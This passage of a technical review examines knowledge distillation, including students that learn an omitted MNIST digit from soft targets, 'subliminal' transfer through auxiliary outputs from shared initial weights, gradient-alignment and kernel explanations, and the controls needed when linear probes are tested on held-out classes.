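| *MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”* | 161 | Soft targets only | 91.9% | +2.7 | 97.8% |

The 2026 reproduction also made other changes. Its teacher trained on shifted images but without dropout, and both networks used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The teacher trained for 12 passes and the student for 20, at a temperature of 20. The results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the accuracy varies between runs.

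In the reproduction, no true labels pushed the output for 3 down, yet its bias ended up too low, so true labels cannot fully explain the low bias. The student's accuracy on 3s rose from about 43 per cent after the first pass to 92 per cent after the last, while its accuracy on the other digits stayed near 98 per cent. This fits the idea that the student learns the general level of each logit quickly and the finer differences that identify a 3 more slowly.

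### The class was in the labels

The student saw no images of 3s, but for every image in its transfer set it was given the teacher's probability that the image was a 3. The teacher had trained on about 6,000 labelled 3s. The student's success therefore shows how much information about a class soft targets can carry, but it doesn't show that a network can discover a missing class unaided.

The soft targets also linked each output to its digit, which ordinary labels cannot do for digits missing from the training data. In the run with only 7s and 8s, the teacher's probabilities for each of the other eight outputs varied from image to image, which allowed the student to tell those outputs apart.

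Behrens and Zdeborová tested the roles of inputs and labels separately. Their teacher was a network with one hidden layer of 500 units that memorised random inputs from 100 classes. In one version, they removed all examples of one class from the student's training data but kept that class's probabilities in the soft targets for the other examples. The student's accuracy on the teacher's held-out examples of the class stayed high. In another version, they kept the class's examples but set its probability to zero in the soft targets for examples of all other classes. Accuracy on the class then fell sharply, while accuracy on the other classes stayed almost normal.

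This control supports the conclusion that the labels carried the information. However, a target of zero also trains the output downwards, as an ordinary label does. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from a suppressed output rather than missing information, and a bias correction might have recovered part of it.

Hard labels can also teach a student about a class it was never shown. Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, trained students on thousands of altered crops of a single picture, labelled by a teacher trained on a full dataset. On ImageNet, a student reached 69 per cent accuracy, although almost none of the 1,000 classes appeared in the picture. The table shows their comparison of labels on two smaller sets of photographs.

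| Label from the teacher | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Five highest probabilities | 93.0% | 64.7% |
| Name of the top class only | 91.9% | 60.8% |

Using only the teacher's top class worked fairly well, presumably because the teacher assigned the crops to many different classes. It would not have worked for the omitted 3s, because an accurate teacher's top class is almost never "3" for another digit. The inputs also mattered, since using random noise as the source image reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 19.5 per cent. This fits the requirement that the transfer inputs cover the relevant directions in feature space.

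### What else soft targets convey

A common explanation is that soft targets tell the student which classes resemble each other. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) separates this from information about individual images by splitting a network's output into two parts:

f(x) = μ_k + δ(x)

Here μ_k is the average output for images of class k, and δ(x) is the difference between the output for image x and that average. When the student's training images include no 3s, the average output for 8s shows how much 8s in general resemble 3s. The deviations show which 8s resemble 3s most, and so which features should raise the logit for "3".

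*What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compared a teacher's average probabilities for wrong classes on CIFAR-100 with the mistakes made by networks trained on ordinary labels. It found a correlation of about 0.85, so much of the average pattern is available without a teacher. Those mistakes would not help a student recognise an omitted class, because a network trained without 3s hardly ever mistakes anything for a 3.

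Kang and Kim also found that distillation changes the features a network learns. They grouped similar directions in the last hidden layers of 60 networks and compared the groups each kind of network used. Students shared 170 groups with their teachers, while networks of the same size trained on ordinary labels shared 96. Students used about 60 groups per image, close to the teachers' 59, while the ordinary networks used about 71. The training images included every class, so these results are evidence about distillation in general, not about how a student represents a missing class.

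Soft targets can also pass on behaviour that no label describes. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher on images with altered colours, then distilled it into a student using images with normal colours. When they changed the colours of test images, the teacher kept the same prediction 92.5 per cent of the time, the distilled student 82.1 per cent and an independently trained student 71.3 per cent. A student distilled from a teacher without the colour training kept its prediction considerably less often than the first distilled student, so the improvement was not just a general effect of soft labels.

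The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, and stopped training some teachers when they had memorised their training examples but not learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, students matched these teachers' poor accuracy on new sums, even after training five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, where the soft targets were almost the same as ordinary labels, some students learned the rule and outperformed their teachers.

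## Learning to classify digits from outputs that carry no class labels

In the omitted-3 experiment, the student received the teacher's probability of "3" for every image. A student can also learn to classify digits without receiving any class probabilities or seeing any digits, if it starts from the same random weights as its teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported this for MNIST in *Subliminal Learning*. They also found a similar effect in language models, where a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too.

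### The experiment with auxiliary outputs

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran the MNIST experiment 100 times with different random weights and noise. Each run had five steps:

1. Create a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and 13 outputs: ten for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no class meaning. Copy it, so that the teacher and the student start with the same random weights.
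2. Train the teacher on 50,000 labelled digits, applying the softmax and the loss only to its ten class outputs.
3. Feed the teacher 60,000 images of random noise and record its three auxiliary outputs for each one.
4. Train the student for five passes to match these auxiliary outputs on the noise images.
5. Test the student on the 10,000 MNIST test digits, using its ten class outputs.

The students classified 55.3 per cent of the test digits correctly on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26.3 to 76.0 per cent. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, got 54.3 per cent with a network that had wider hidden layers and no biases.

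Training the teacher leaves its auxiliary rows unchanged because its loss does not include the auxiliary outputs. Those outputs still change because training changes the features that all 13 outputs share. The student's loss includes only the auxiliary outputs, so its class rows receive no gradient and keep their random starting values. Any improvement in the student's class outputs must therefore come from changes in its features.

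### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small gradient descent step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation for squared error.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and d the change in the teacher's weights during its training. Let a(x) be the auxiliary outputs for a noise image x, and A(x) the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights at θ₀. If d is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs are approximately:

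a_T(x) ≈ a₀(x) + A(x)d

The student starts at θ₀, so its auxiliary outputs are a₀(x), and the error it has to correct is A(x)d. One gradient step of size η changes its weights by:

Δ = η A(x)ᵀA(x)d

The inner product of this change with the teacher's is:

d·Δ = η |A(x)d|² ≥ 0

The result is a square, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left the auxiliary outputs for this image unchanged, which Brockers and colleagues say almost never happens with random noise. If the teacher took only one small gradient step, then d points in the direction of steepest descent on the teacher's class loss, and the student's step lowers that loss too.

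The proof assumes that both networks start from the same weights, that the teacher's weights change little and that the student's step is small. It covers only the first step and gives no lower limit on how far the student moves towards the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues observed a measurable effect in MNIST networks even after a single step of stochastic gradient descent.

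A very small network illustrates the theorem. It has one input x and two features, u₁x and u₂x, with both weights starting at 0. The class row (1, 0) and the auxiliary row (1, 1) stay fixed. Training the teacher to raise its class output for x = 1 changes its weights to (0.3, 0), which also raises its auxiliary output to 0.3. A student trained to produce 0.3 on its auxiliary output changes both weights equally and ends at (0.15, 0.15). Its class output is now 0.15, half the teacher's, although it was trained only on the auxiliary output. The table shows the results for other rows.

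| Teacher's auxiliary row | Student's auxiliary row | Student's class row | Student's weights after training | Student's class output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.15, 0.15) | 0.15 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.15, −0.15) | 0.15 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.15, 0.15) | −0.15 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0.15, 0.15) | −0.15 |

If the teacher and student have the same auxiliary row and the same class row, the student's class output moves in the right direction, whatever the auxiliary row is. If their auxiliary rows differ, the student can learn the wrong features. If only their class rows differ, the student learns the same features as in the first case, but its class row maps them to the wrong outputs.

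### Why random class rows can classify digits

The student's class rows are random numbers, so they can classify digits only if the student's features come to fit them. The teacher's class rows started from the same numbers, and training adapted the teacher's features to those rows. A student that acquires similar features can therefore classify digits with its own rows, as long as the teacher's rows have not moved too far from their starting values.

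Brockers and colleagues explain why the teacher's rows roughly keep their directions. If a layer has many more features than classes, random class rows are nearly at right angles to each other. At first the features of different digits are mixed together, so a class row gets no strong gradient in any direction. But each image's features do get a clear gradient, which pushes them towards the image's own class row and away from the others. Once the digits have separated along the rows, updates to a row point mostly along the row itself, so they change its length more than its direction.

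The teacher's class rows do move, however. Chauhan and Shah found that the rows in one of their teachers changed by 36 per cent of their starting size, not much less than the first layer's 41 per cent. But a row that changes by 36 per cent of its length can turn by at most about 21 degrees, so the student's unchanged row would still point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's.

In very wide layers, transfer can fail even when the teacher and student start out identical. As Brockers and colleagues increased the number of features, the student's accuracy first rose and then collapsed, while the teacher's stayed high. The main cause was random drift in the student's auxiliary rows; freezing those rows made the decline much slower. The teacher's class rows also drifted further in wide layers. One likely reason is that a wide random layer already makes the digits easy to separate, so the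 teacher can reduce its loss by changing the readout. When they trained only the teacher's class rows and biases, the teacher's accuracy rose with layer width.

### Resetting one part of the student at a time

Brockers and colleagues call the class rows and biases the class head, and the auxiliary rows and biases the auxiliary head. They argue that transfer depends on two conditions:

1. The student's features on digits must come close enough to the teacher's, which mainly requires compatible auxiliary heads.
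2. The student's class head, which its training never changes, must be close enough to the teacher's class head after training.

To test this, they gave different parts of the student new random weights before training it and averaged the results over 20 runs. Resetting the first hidden layer, the second or both reduced the student's accuracy, but transfer still occurred if there were enough auxiliary outputs. Resetting the auxiliary head reduced accuracy severely. Resetting the class head reduced it to chance for every number of auxiliary outputs they tried.

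That last result was inevitable because, for any test image, each of the ten new class outputs is equally likely to have the highest logit. The average accuracy over many random class heads is therefore exactly 10 per cent, however good the features are. The same symmetry prevents a classifier from distinguishing two unused outputs.

A single student with a random class head can do well by luck. Suppose its features separate the digits perfectly and the head assigns each digit to a different output at random. About a quarter of such students would have at least two digits assigned to the right outputs, which gives an accuracy of at least 20 per cent. A result at that level from one run is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

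Smaller changes to the heads had smaller effects. Brockers and colleagues added random noise to the student's auxiliary head and derived an approximate upper limit on how well its first updates could align with the teacher's. The limit is the original alignment multiplied by 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the size of the noise relative to the random starting weights. Noise half as large as the weights would therefore leave at most 89 per cent of the alignment. The measured alignment followed this limit closely in the first hidden layer but fell faster in the second. Training partly corrected the noise in the auxiliary head but could not correct noise in the class head, which receives no gradient.

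### How many auxiliary outputs and noise images the student needs

Brockers and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary outputs and noise images, using squared error and letting the teacher and student start from the same weights. With only one auxiliary output, accuracy rose with the number of noise images to a peak of about 83 per cent and then declined. (This would not work with a softmax, because a softmax over one output always gives 1.)

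A single output without class meaning can help a student distinguish ten digits because the student receives a value of that output for every noise image. In the theorem's linear approximation, each value gives one equation for the teacher's weight change d. Different images give different equations, so many images can constrain d along many directions in weight space.

When the student had 1,000 noise images per pass instead of the usual 60,000, adding auxiliary outputs raised its accuracy to only about 29 per cent before it levelled off. Brockers and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients. In their design, the number of images equals the batch size times the number of updates, so the student also had smaller batches or fewer updates. Its accuracy may have levelled off because of too little training as well as too few images.

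Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the kind of image also matters. Uniform and Gaussian noise worked best. Real MNIST digits without labels worked less well, and digits with shuffled pixels or a single constant image did even worse. They attribute this to noise activating a wider range of feature directions than digits do.

### Learning from a teacher with different hidden layers

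The one-step theorem does not apply if the student's hidden layers start from different random weights. Matching the teacher's auxiliary outputs can still determine the student's features. If both networks have the same auxiliary rows W_A and biases, a student that matches the outputs on an image x satisfies:

W_A h_S(x) = W_A h_T(x)

If W_A has as many linearly independent rows as there are features, these auxiliary rows span the feature space, so the features h_S(x) must equal h_T(x). In the omitted-3 experiment, the images had to span that space to determine the missing class row.

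With fewer auxiliary outputs, the student matches the teacher only in the feature directions those rows cover. Brockers and colleagues estimate that m random auxiliary rows pass on about m/d of the teacher's class signal, where d is now the number of features. With 256 features, ten auxiliary outputs would pass on about 4 per cent of the signal, and 128 would pass on half. The student's other feature directions keep untrained values, which add noise to its class outputs. This explains why students with new hidden layers needed more auxiliary outputs.

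The equation also has to hold for digits, although the student trains on noise. Students whose first hidden layer was too narrow could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, and those whose first hidden layer was too wide mostly overfitted the noise. Within these limits, transfer worked for students with one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher, and for a convolutional student. The convolutional student needed noise in which neighbouring pixels were similar, because independent random pixels did not reliably activate its filters. On handwritten characters with more classes, the students' accuracy fell faster than the teacher's.

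### Gradient alignment throughout training

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment that the theorem guarantees for the first step continues during training. At each step, they compared the gradient of the student's training loss on the auxiliary outputs with the gradient of its class loss on 10,000 labelled digits that neither network had trained on, both taken at the student's current weights. If the two gradients have a positive inner product, a small step that improves the imitation also improves the classification.

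The inner product was positive on 78 per cent of the steps, but the cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. Transfer therefore came from a slight but persistent bias over nearly 300 updates.

They then removed this bias. Whenever the inner product was positive, they subtracted the part of the update that pointed along the class gradient. Average accuracy fell from 55.3 to 10.1 per cent, while the student's loss on the auxiliary outputs hardly changed.

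The drop in accuracy is unsurprising, because the intervention used labelled digits to remove the part of each update that would have improved classification. The unchanged imitation loss is more informative, because it means that two students can match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise equally well while one classifies more than half of the digits correctly and the other does no better than guessing. With three auxiliary outputs, successful imitation therefore does not determine the class outputs, which also depend on the path that gradient descent takes from the starting weights.

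The transfer persisted when Kitkana and Arora weakened the alignment. They added a penalty that kept the student's auxiliary outputs close to their starting values early in training, then gradually phased the penalty out. Accuracy fell only to 49.0 per cent.

### The kernel account

The measured alignment does not explain why the two gradients should be aligned at all. Li and colleagues address this by calculating how a student's update on a noise image changes its class logits on a digit. They assume that the teacher has taken one small step on that digit from the shared starting weights. With W_C for the class rows and W_A for the auxiliary rows, the change in the class logits is approximately:

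Δz ≈ η η_T M Mᵀ (p − q), with M = W_C K W_Aᵀ

Here η and η_T are the step sizes of the student and the teacher, and p − q is the target minus the output for the digit. The kernel matrix K measures how strongly weight changes that alter the noise image's features also alter the digit's. The inner product of Δz with p − q is η η_T |Mᵀ(p − q)|², which cannot be negative. The student's class logits therefore move in a direction that lowers the loss on the digit, although the student never receives p.

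M appears twice because the class signal passes through it in both directions. Training the teacher changes its auxiliary outputs through the shared features, and training the student to imitate those outputs changes the student's class outputs. If the teacher and student start with different weights, the two matrices are no longer transposes of each other and the product can be negative.

A real teacher takes many steps on many images, which adds terms of either sign to the formula. Li and colleagues treat these terms as noise that averages out during training. Kitkana and Arora's measurements fit this idea, but the averaging is an assumption, not part of the proof.

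The formula also suggests that having few auxiliary outputs should limit transfer, because the rank of M cannot exceed the number of outputs. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply between one and ten outputs and then levelled off, with a maximum of about 83 per cent. But Brockers and colleagues reached a similar accuracy with one output. The two results are compatible if the rank limit applies to each noise image separately, since updates from many images can together cover more directions.

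### Shared weights as a coordinate system

Chauhan and Shah describe the shared starting weights as a common coordinate system. In their account, the final layer defines what each direction in feature space means, and training the student to imitate the teacher changes the student's earlier layers until its features use the same directions as the teacher's. They contrast this with the explanation that the student succeeds only because the auxiliary outputs contain enough information about the digits.

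One of their tests varied the teacher's learning rate. Higher rates move its weights further from the shared start.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

At the highest rate shown, the teacher still classified digits well, but the student learned nothing that let its class outputs do the same. On real digits, the teacher's auxiliary outputs carried about 1.8 bits of information about the class, nearly the same as at a lower rate where transfer worked.

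Chauhan and Shah measured the similarity of the networks' features with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 for features that match up to rotation and overall scale. In the learning-rate test, CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89 as the student's accuracy collapsed. In another test, they moved the teacher's starting weights gradually away from the student's. Accuracy closely followed CKA, with a correlation of 0.98, and was halfway through its decline when CKA was about 0.85. Transfer was therefore partial at a CKA of 0.89 in this test but absent at the same value in the learning-rate test, so feature similarity alone cannot explain both results. CKA ignores rotations, but a fixed class head is sensitive to them, so the teacher's features or class rows may have turned too far for the student's head to fit them.

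In a third test, students imitated the average auxiliary outputs of several teachers with different starting weights. Accuracy fell from 64.3 per cent with one teacher to 34.8 per cent with two and 19.8 per cent with five, although the averaged outputs carried about as much information about the digits as a single teacher's. This supports the coordinate account, but the information was measured in the teachers' outputs on digits, and the student receives only their outputs on noise. Each additional teacher also contributes a random starting function, which the student has to imitate along with anything the teacher learned about digits.

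### Does the student need the same starting weights?

Li and colleagues call shared starting weights a strict requirement, and Chauhan and Shah also treat them as the basis of the effect. Brockers and colleagues disagree because their students learned with new random hidden layers. The table shows the controls in the first two studies. Chauhan and Shah's two baselines differ because each used a different set of random seeds.

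| Source | Change to the experiment | Student's accuracy without the change | Student's accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and Shah | Student's first layer frozen | 42.3% | 15.2% |
| Chauhan and Shah | Student's final layer frozen | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| Chauhan and Shah | New auxiliary rows | 64.3% | 38.0% |
| Chauhan and Shah | New rows for all outputs | 64.3% | 9.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Student's final layer frozen | 75.2% | 73.1% |
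| Li and colleagues | Student's earlier layers frozen | 75.2% | 8.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Teacher trained from other starting weights | 75.2% | 9.5% |

The last control is Li and colleagues' main experimental evidence that the teacher and student must share starting weights. But a teacher with different starting weights differs from the student in its hidden layers, auxiliary rows and class rows. A mismatched class head alone would reduce accuracy to chance, so this control cannot show whether the hidden layers have to match. Brockers and colleagues changed these parts separately, which makes their experiment the better test. The one-step theorem and the kernel formula prove that shared starting weights favour transfer, but leave open whether transfer can happen without them.

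The evidence therefore supports a narrower requirement, that the student have a class head compatible with the teacher's and either similar starting weights in its hidden layers or a compatible auxiliary head. Chauhan and Shah's students with new auxiliary rows fit this requirement, since their hidden layers kept the teacher's starting weights and they still reached 38.0 per cent. Brockers and colleagues add that good accuracy requires both matching hidden layers and matching auxiliary heads, and that students with neither should learn nothing useful.

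These results come from small networks and handwritten characters, and the effect may depend on different conditions elsewhere. In language models, for instance, Blank and colleagues found the effect with optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent.

### What the accuracy shows about the student's features

Because the class head stays fixed, the student's accuracy is unusually direct evidence of a change in its features. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' student rose from 8.4 per cent before training to 75.2 per cent afterwards, with the same class rows. Unlike a linear probe, the class head was not trained on labelled digits. The student's features must therefore have come to separate the digits along directions that the fixed class rows could use to classify them.

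Random features already work well on MNIST with a trained readout, so much of the information needed to classify digits is available before distillation. Training on the auxiliary outputs may have mainly rearranged that information to fit the class rows. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether this happened or the network learned new features.

The student also had help in finding the ten classes. The teacher learned them from labelled digits and arranged its features around its class rows. The student started with nearly the same rows, so each of its outputs already corresponded to the right digit before it trained on any noise images. This link between output and digit came from the shared starting weights, whereas in the omitted-3 experiment it came from soft targets.

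Without that link, the same features give chance accuracy on average. Resetting the class head does not affect the student's training, so, all else equal, a student with a reset head learns exactly the same features as one that classifies most digits correctly. We therefore cannot infer what those features contain from the reset student's failure to classify digits.

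## Linear probes on held-out classes and the controls they need

A network with good features still classifies at chance if its final-layer weights for each class do not fit those features. A linear probe avoids this problem by replacing the final layer with a new one, which the experimenter fits to labelled examples. The probe's accuracy depends on the features, the labelled examples and the probe itself, so experimenters need controls before they can attribute a high score to the features.

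### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio fit a separate probe to each layer they want to examine. If h is the vector of features at that layer, the probe computes:

q = softmax(Vh + c)

The experimenter trains the probe's new weights V and biases c to minimise the cross-entropy. No gradient passes from the probe into the network, so the measurement leaves the network unchanged. The loss is convex in V and c, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a low score is unlikely to come from an unlucky starting point.

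The experimenter then tests the probe on other inputs. Its accuracy measures how well a linear rule, fitted to that many examples, separates the classes. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Alain and Bengio's probes had an error of 99 per cent on the raw pixels, 94 per cent after the first block of layers, 77 per cent after the eighth and 31 per cent after the sixteenth and last. The layers had made the information about the class easier for a linear rule to use, without adding any.

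A probe with very many features can fit its training labels by chance. The early layers of Inception v3, another image network, produce a few million features per image. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 random features from each layer and admitted that this was not entirely fair, because some layers had 4,000 features and others more than 400,000.

A linear probe can score low even when the features contain the information. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output network in place of the usual final layer. The transformer reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same features reached only about 20 per cent. With an ordinary linear final layer, this gap cannot occur for classes that the network classifies correctly, but it can occur for a held-out class, because training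 never required a linear rule to recognise that class.

### Why a probe cannot test whether the network would name the class

Suppose a network trained on cats, dogs and birds has two features. Photographs of foxes give (3, 1) and photographs of wolves give (1, 3). If the output layer's weights for "dog" are (1, 1) and the other classes get lower logits, the network labels both animals dogs.

An experimenter now fits a probe to labelled foxes and wolves. The probe might learn the row (1, −1) for "fox" and (−1, 1) for "wolf". A fox gets logits of 2 and −2, and so a 98 per cent probability of "fox". The features already separated the two animals, but the experimenter's labels connected those features to the word "fox". If the experimenter had swapped the two names, the probe would have learned the swapped names just as well.

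The probe therefore provides the class row that the network lacks. In the digit classifier trained without 8s, every training example lowered the output for "8". When a probe is trained, images of 8s have a target of 1 for that class and pull its row towards their features. So the network can score zero on 8s while a probe on the same features scores nearly 100 per cent. An experimenter has to use the network's own output to find out whether the network would name the class.

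### What training on the seen classes does to the features

A probe can separate held-out classes only if training on the other classes leaves a usable difference between them. The derivative of the loss with respect to the features is a weighted sum of the final layer's rows, one for each class. Each weight is the output minus the target for that class, and the weights add up to zero, so with K classes the derivative always lies in a space of at most K − 1 dimensions. Variation within a class does not help reduce the loss, and training can shrink that variation. Training a network to recognise "dog" does not require it to preserve the differences between two breeds, but a probe for those breeds would depend on them.

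Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, estimated how densely ImageNet images were packed in different parts of the feature space at each layer of ResNet152. The first layers removed patterns irrelevant to classification, and at layer 34 the images formed a single peak of density. By layer 97 there were two peaks, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for the final classes appeared only around layer 140, close to the output. The features a probe receives for an image of an unseen animal may therefore be quite different at layer 97 and at the last layer.

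Papyan, Han and Donoho described the extreme case, known as neural collapse, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020). They kept training classifiers that already fitted all their training examples. The features of each class converged towards their mean, and the K class means spread out until they were equally far from their common centre and at equal angles to each other. Each class's row of weights came to point in the same direction as its mean.

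The angle follows from a short calculation. Subtract the overall mean from each class mean and scale the results to length 1. These vectors m₁, …, m_K add up to zero. If c is the cosine of the angle between any two of them, then:

0 = |m₁ + … + m_K|² = K + K(K − 1)c

This gives c = −1/(K − 1). For three classes the cosine is −1/2, so the means are 120 degrees apart. In suitable coordinates they are:

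- class A: (1, 0)
- class B: (−0.5, 0.866)
- class C: (−0.5, −0.866)

The three vectors sum to zero, so they lie in a plane, even if the network has 2,048 features. Saurez and colleagues use the same argument to show that K linearly separable values need at most K − 1 dimensions.

Neural collapse describes the training images of the seen classes. To see what it could mean for unseen classes, suppose the network maps every image into this plane and discards everything else. A probe then has only two dimensions for separating the new classes. If class D lands at 0.6A + 0.4B, or (0.4, 0.35), and class E at 0.6A + 0.4C, or (0.4, −0.35), the second coordinate separates them. If D and E differ only in a direction the network has discarded, they land on the same point, and no probe can tell them apart better than chance.

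An unseen class can also land in the middle, at (0, 0). A readout can still separate it from A, B and C by using their three means as the weight rows for the seen classes and giving the new class a constant logit of 0.5. An image of A then has a logit of 1 for "A", which exceeds 0.5. An image in the middle has a logit of 0 for all three seen classes, so the readout assigns it to the new class. But no readout can separate two unseen classes that both land at (0, 0).

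A softmax readout can divide a plane into many regions, so having only two dimensions does not by itself limit the number of classes. But training on A, B and C does not push the network to put D and E in different regions. Training on more classes leaves more dimensions, and full collapse on ImageNet would leave 999.

### Whether stronger class separation helps or harms new classes

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained networks on ImageNet with several loss functions and regularisers, then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features for other datasets. Many of the alternatives gave higher ImageNet accuracy than ordinary softmax cross-entropy, but their features worked substantially worse on the new tasks. Networks with tighter, more widely separated ImageNet classes tended to have less transferable features,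 which fits the idea that separating the training classes removes variation that other classes need. The networks' features differed mainly in the last few layers, and the choice of loss made little difference when the researchers retrained the whole network on the new task.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argued in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that collapse can help. They measured how well two classes are separated by dividing their spread by the distance between their means:

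V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2|μ₁ − μ₂|²)

A small V means that a few labelled examples are enough to locate each class. Galanti and colleagues treat the training classes as a random sample from a larger population of classes. They argue that if the network has trained on enough of them, V will also be small for new classes from the same population. In experiments, they found this clustering in classes the networks had not trained on.

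Kornblith and colleagues compared loss functions on the same training classes and tested the networks on other datasets, whose classes need not resemble the training classes. Galanti and colleagues explain why a network trained on many classes can learn similar new ones from a few examples. Neither result shows that collapse helps or harms held-out classes in general. Collapse should help when a new class differs from the others in ways the training classes also differ, and harm when recognizing the new class depends on variation within a training class.

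### Fifteen seen classes and five unseen ones

Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, tested image networks on held-out classes. They further trained six networks already trained on ImageNet, four of them transformers, on 15 classes from CIFAR-100. They then measured how well the networks' features separated five other CIFAR-100 classes: sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses. In a second experiment, they trained the networks to recognise 15 Chinese calligraphers from their handwriting and tested them on five others.

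The linear probe was fitted to 500 labelled images of the unseen classes and tested on 360 more. Images were also grouped with k-means, which clusters nearby points without using labels. The clusters were scored by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if they are unrelated to the true classes and 1 if they match exactly. The table gives the score of each network's best layer on the unseen classes.

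| Network | Flowers, linear probe | Flowers, clustering | Calligraphers, linear probe | Calligraphers, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 90% | 0.26 | 97% | 0.68 |
| Swin Transformer | 67% | 0.04 | 93% | 0.59 |
| Pyramid ViT | 82% | 0.21 | 95% | 0.76 |
| CvT | 80% | 0.15 | 96% | 0.63 |
| PoolFormer | 83% | 0.22 | 96% | 0.78 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 80% | 0.15 | 96% | 0.50 |

All six networks correctly classified at least 92 per cent of new images from the 15 seen CIFAR-100 classes, and clustering scores on those classes ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. The flowers barely clustered, but the probe identified them far more often than the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

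A linear probe can separate classes that clustering does not, because the probe can ignore most of the variation in the features. Suppose two classes differ by 2 units in one feature, while a second feature, unrelated to the class, varies by 20 units. K-means will mostly divide the images by the second feature, because that most reduces the distances within clusters, but a probe can give that feature a weight of zero. Clustering therefore tests whether the classes dominate the arrangement of the features, while a probe tests only whether they are linearly separable.

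The layer that best separated the unseen classes varied between networks. It was in the first third of ViT and at the end of Swin. The best layer for flowers was usually also the best for calligraphers, which Dyballa and colleagues attribute to the architecture. But each network started both experiments from the same ImageNet weights, so its pretraining could explain the agreement equally well.

The pretrained ImageNet weights also complicate the claim that the flowers were unseen. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include daisies and yellow lady's slippers, a kind of orchid, although Dyballa and colleagues chose flowers because they believed it contained no flower species. The networks had therefore trained on one kind of orchid before the experiment. Even without that overlap, ImageNet training would have given them features for petals, leaves and colours. Dyballa and colleagues held the flowers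 out of only the second stage of training, and their tables do not include a probe on the networks before that stage. The 90 per cent for ViT could therefore come mostly from ImageNet training, and training on the 15 seen classes may have raised or lowered it.

A ViT layer has at least 768 features, more than the 500 images used to fit the probe, so by Cover's count the probe could have fitted any labels if the features were in general position. Only its accuracy on the other 360 images is therefore informative. At 80 per cent, that accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap between ViT and Swin is large relative to the error, but the gap between CvT and Pyramid ViT is not.

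### Held out from the probe or held out from the network

Dyballa and colleagues fitted their probe to labelled examples of classes the network had not trained on. Some experiments instead leave a class out of the probe's training and check whether the probe can still identify it. This tests whether the probe generalises to a class that the network may have trained on extensively.

Saurez and colleagues fitted a probe to the names of the odd-numbered months and tested it on the even-numbered ones. Their probe is a matrix that transforms a language model's activations so that those for each class name lie close to that class's reference vector. In plots of the transformed activations, the even-numbered months clustered around the right reference vectors. They conclude that the probe had learned a general structure rather than merely memorising its training classes, but they give no accuracy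 for this test.

February and April appeared throughout the language model's training text, and Saurez and colleagues obtain the reference vector for each class by running the class's name through that same model. The result is therefore evidence that the model represents even and odd months similarly, but not that a model trained without the even months would have useful features for them. Testing that would require removing those months from the training text.

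Taking the reference vectors from the model has an advantage over an ordinary probe because the experimenter's labels no longer determine which name goes with which group of examples. A correct match therefore depends on a link the model has learned. In other experiments, Saurez and colleagues classified descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" by comparing them with the model's activations for country names, without fitting a probe. With the language model LLaMA3-8B, this method classified 83 per cent of the descriptions correctly, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing among five countries. The 83 per cent figure is for the best of the model's many attention heads, so it is probably somewhat too high.

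A probe can also be tested on a class it wasn't trained on by assuming that the classes form a particular shape. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that two language models represent the days of the week in a circle in many of their layers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used this by fitting a circular probe to six days and testing it on the seventh. If the days are evenly spaced, the six leave one gap where the seventh should fall, but it will fall there only if the model has learned where that day belongs.

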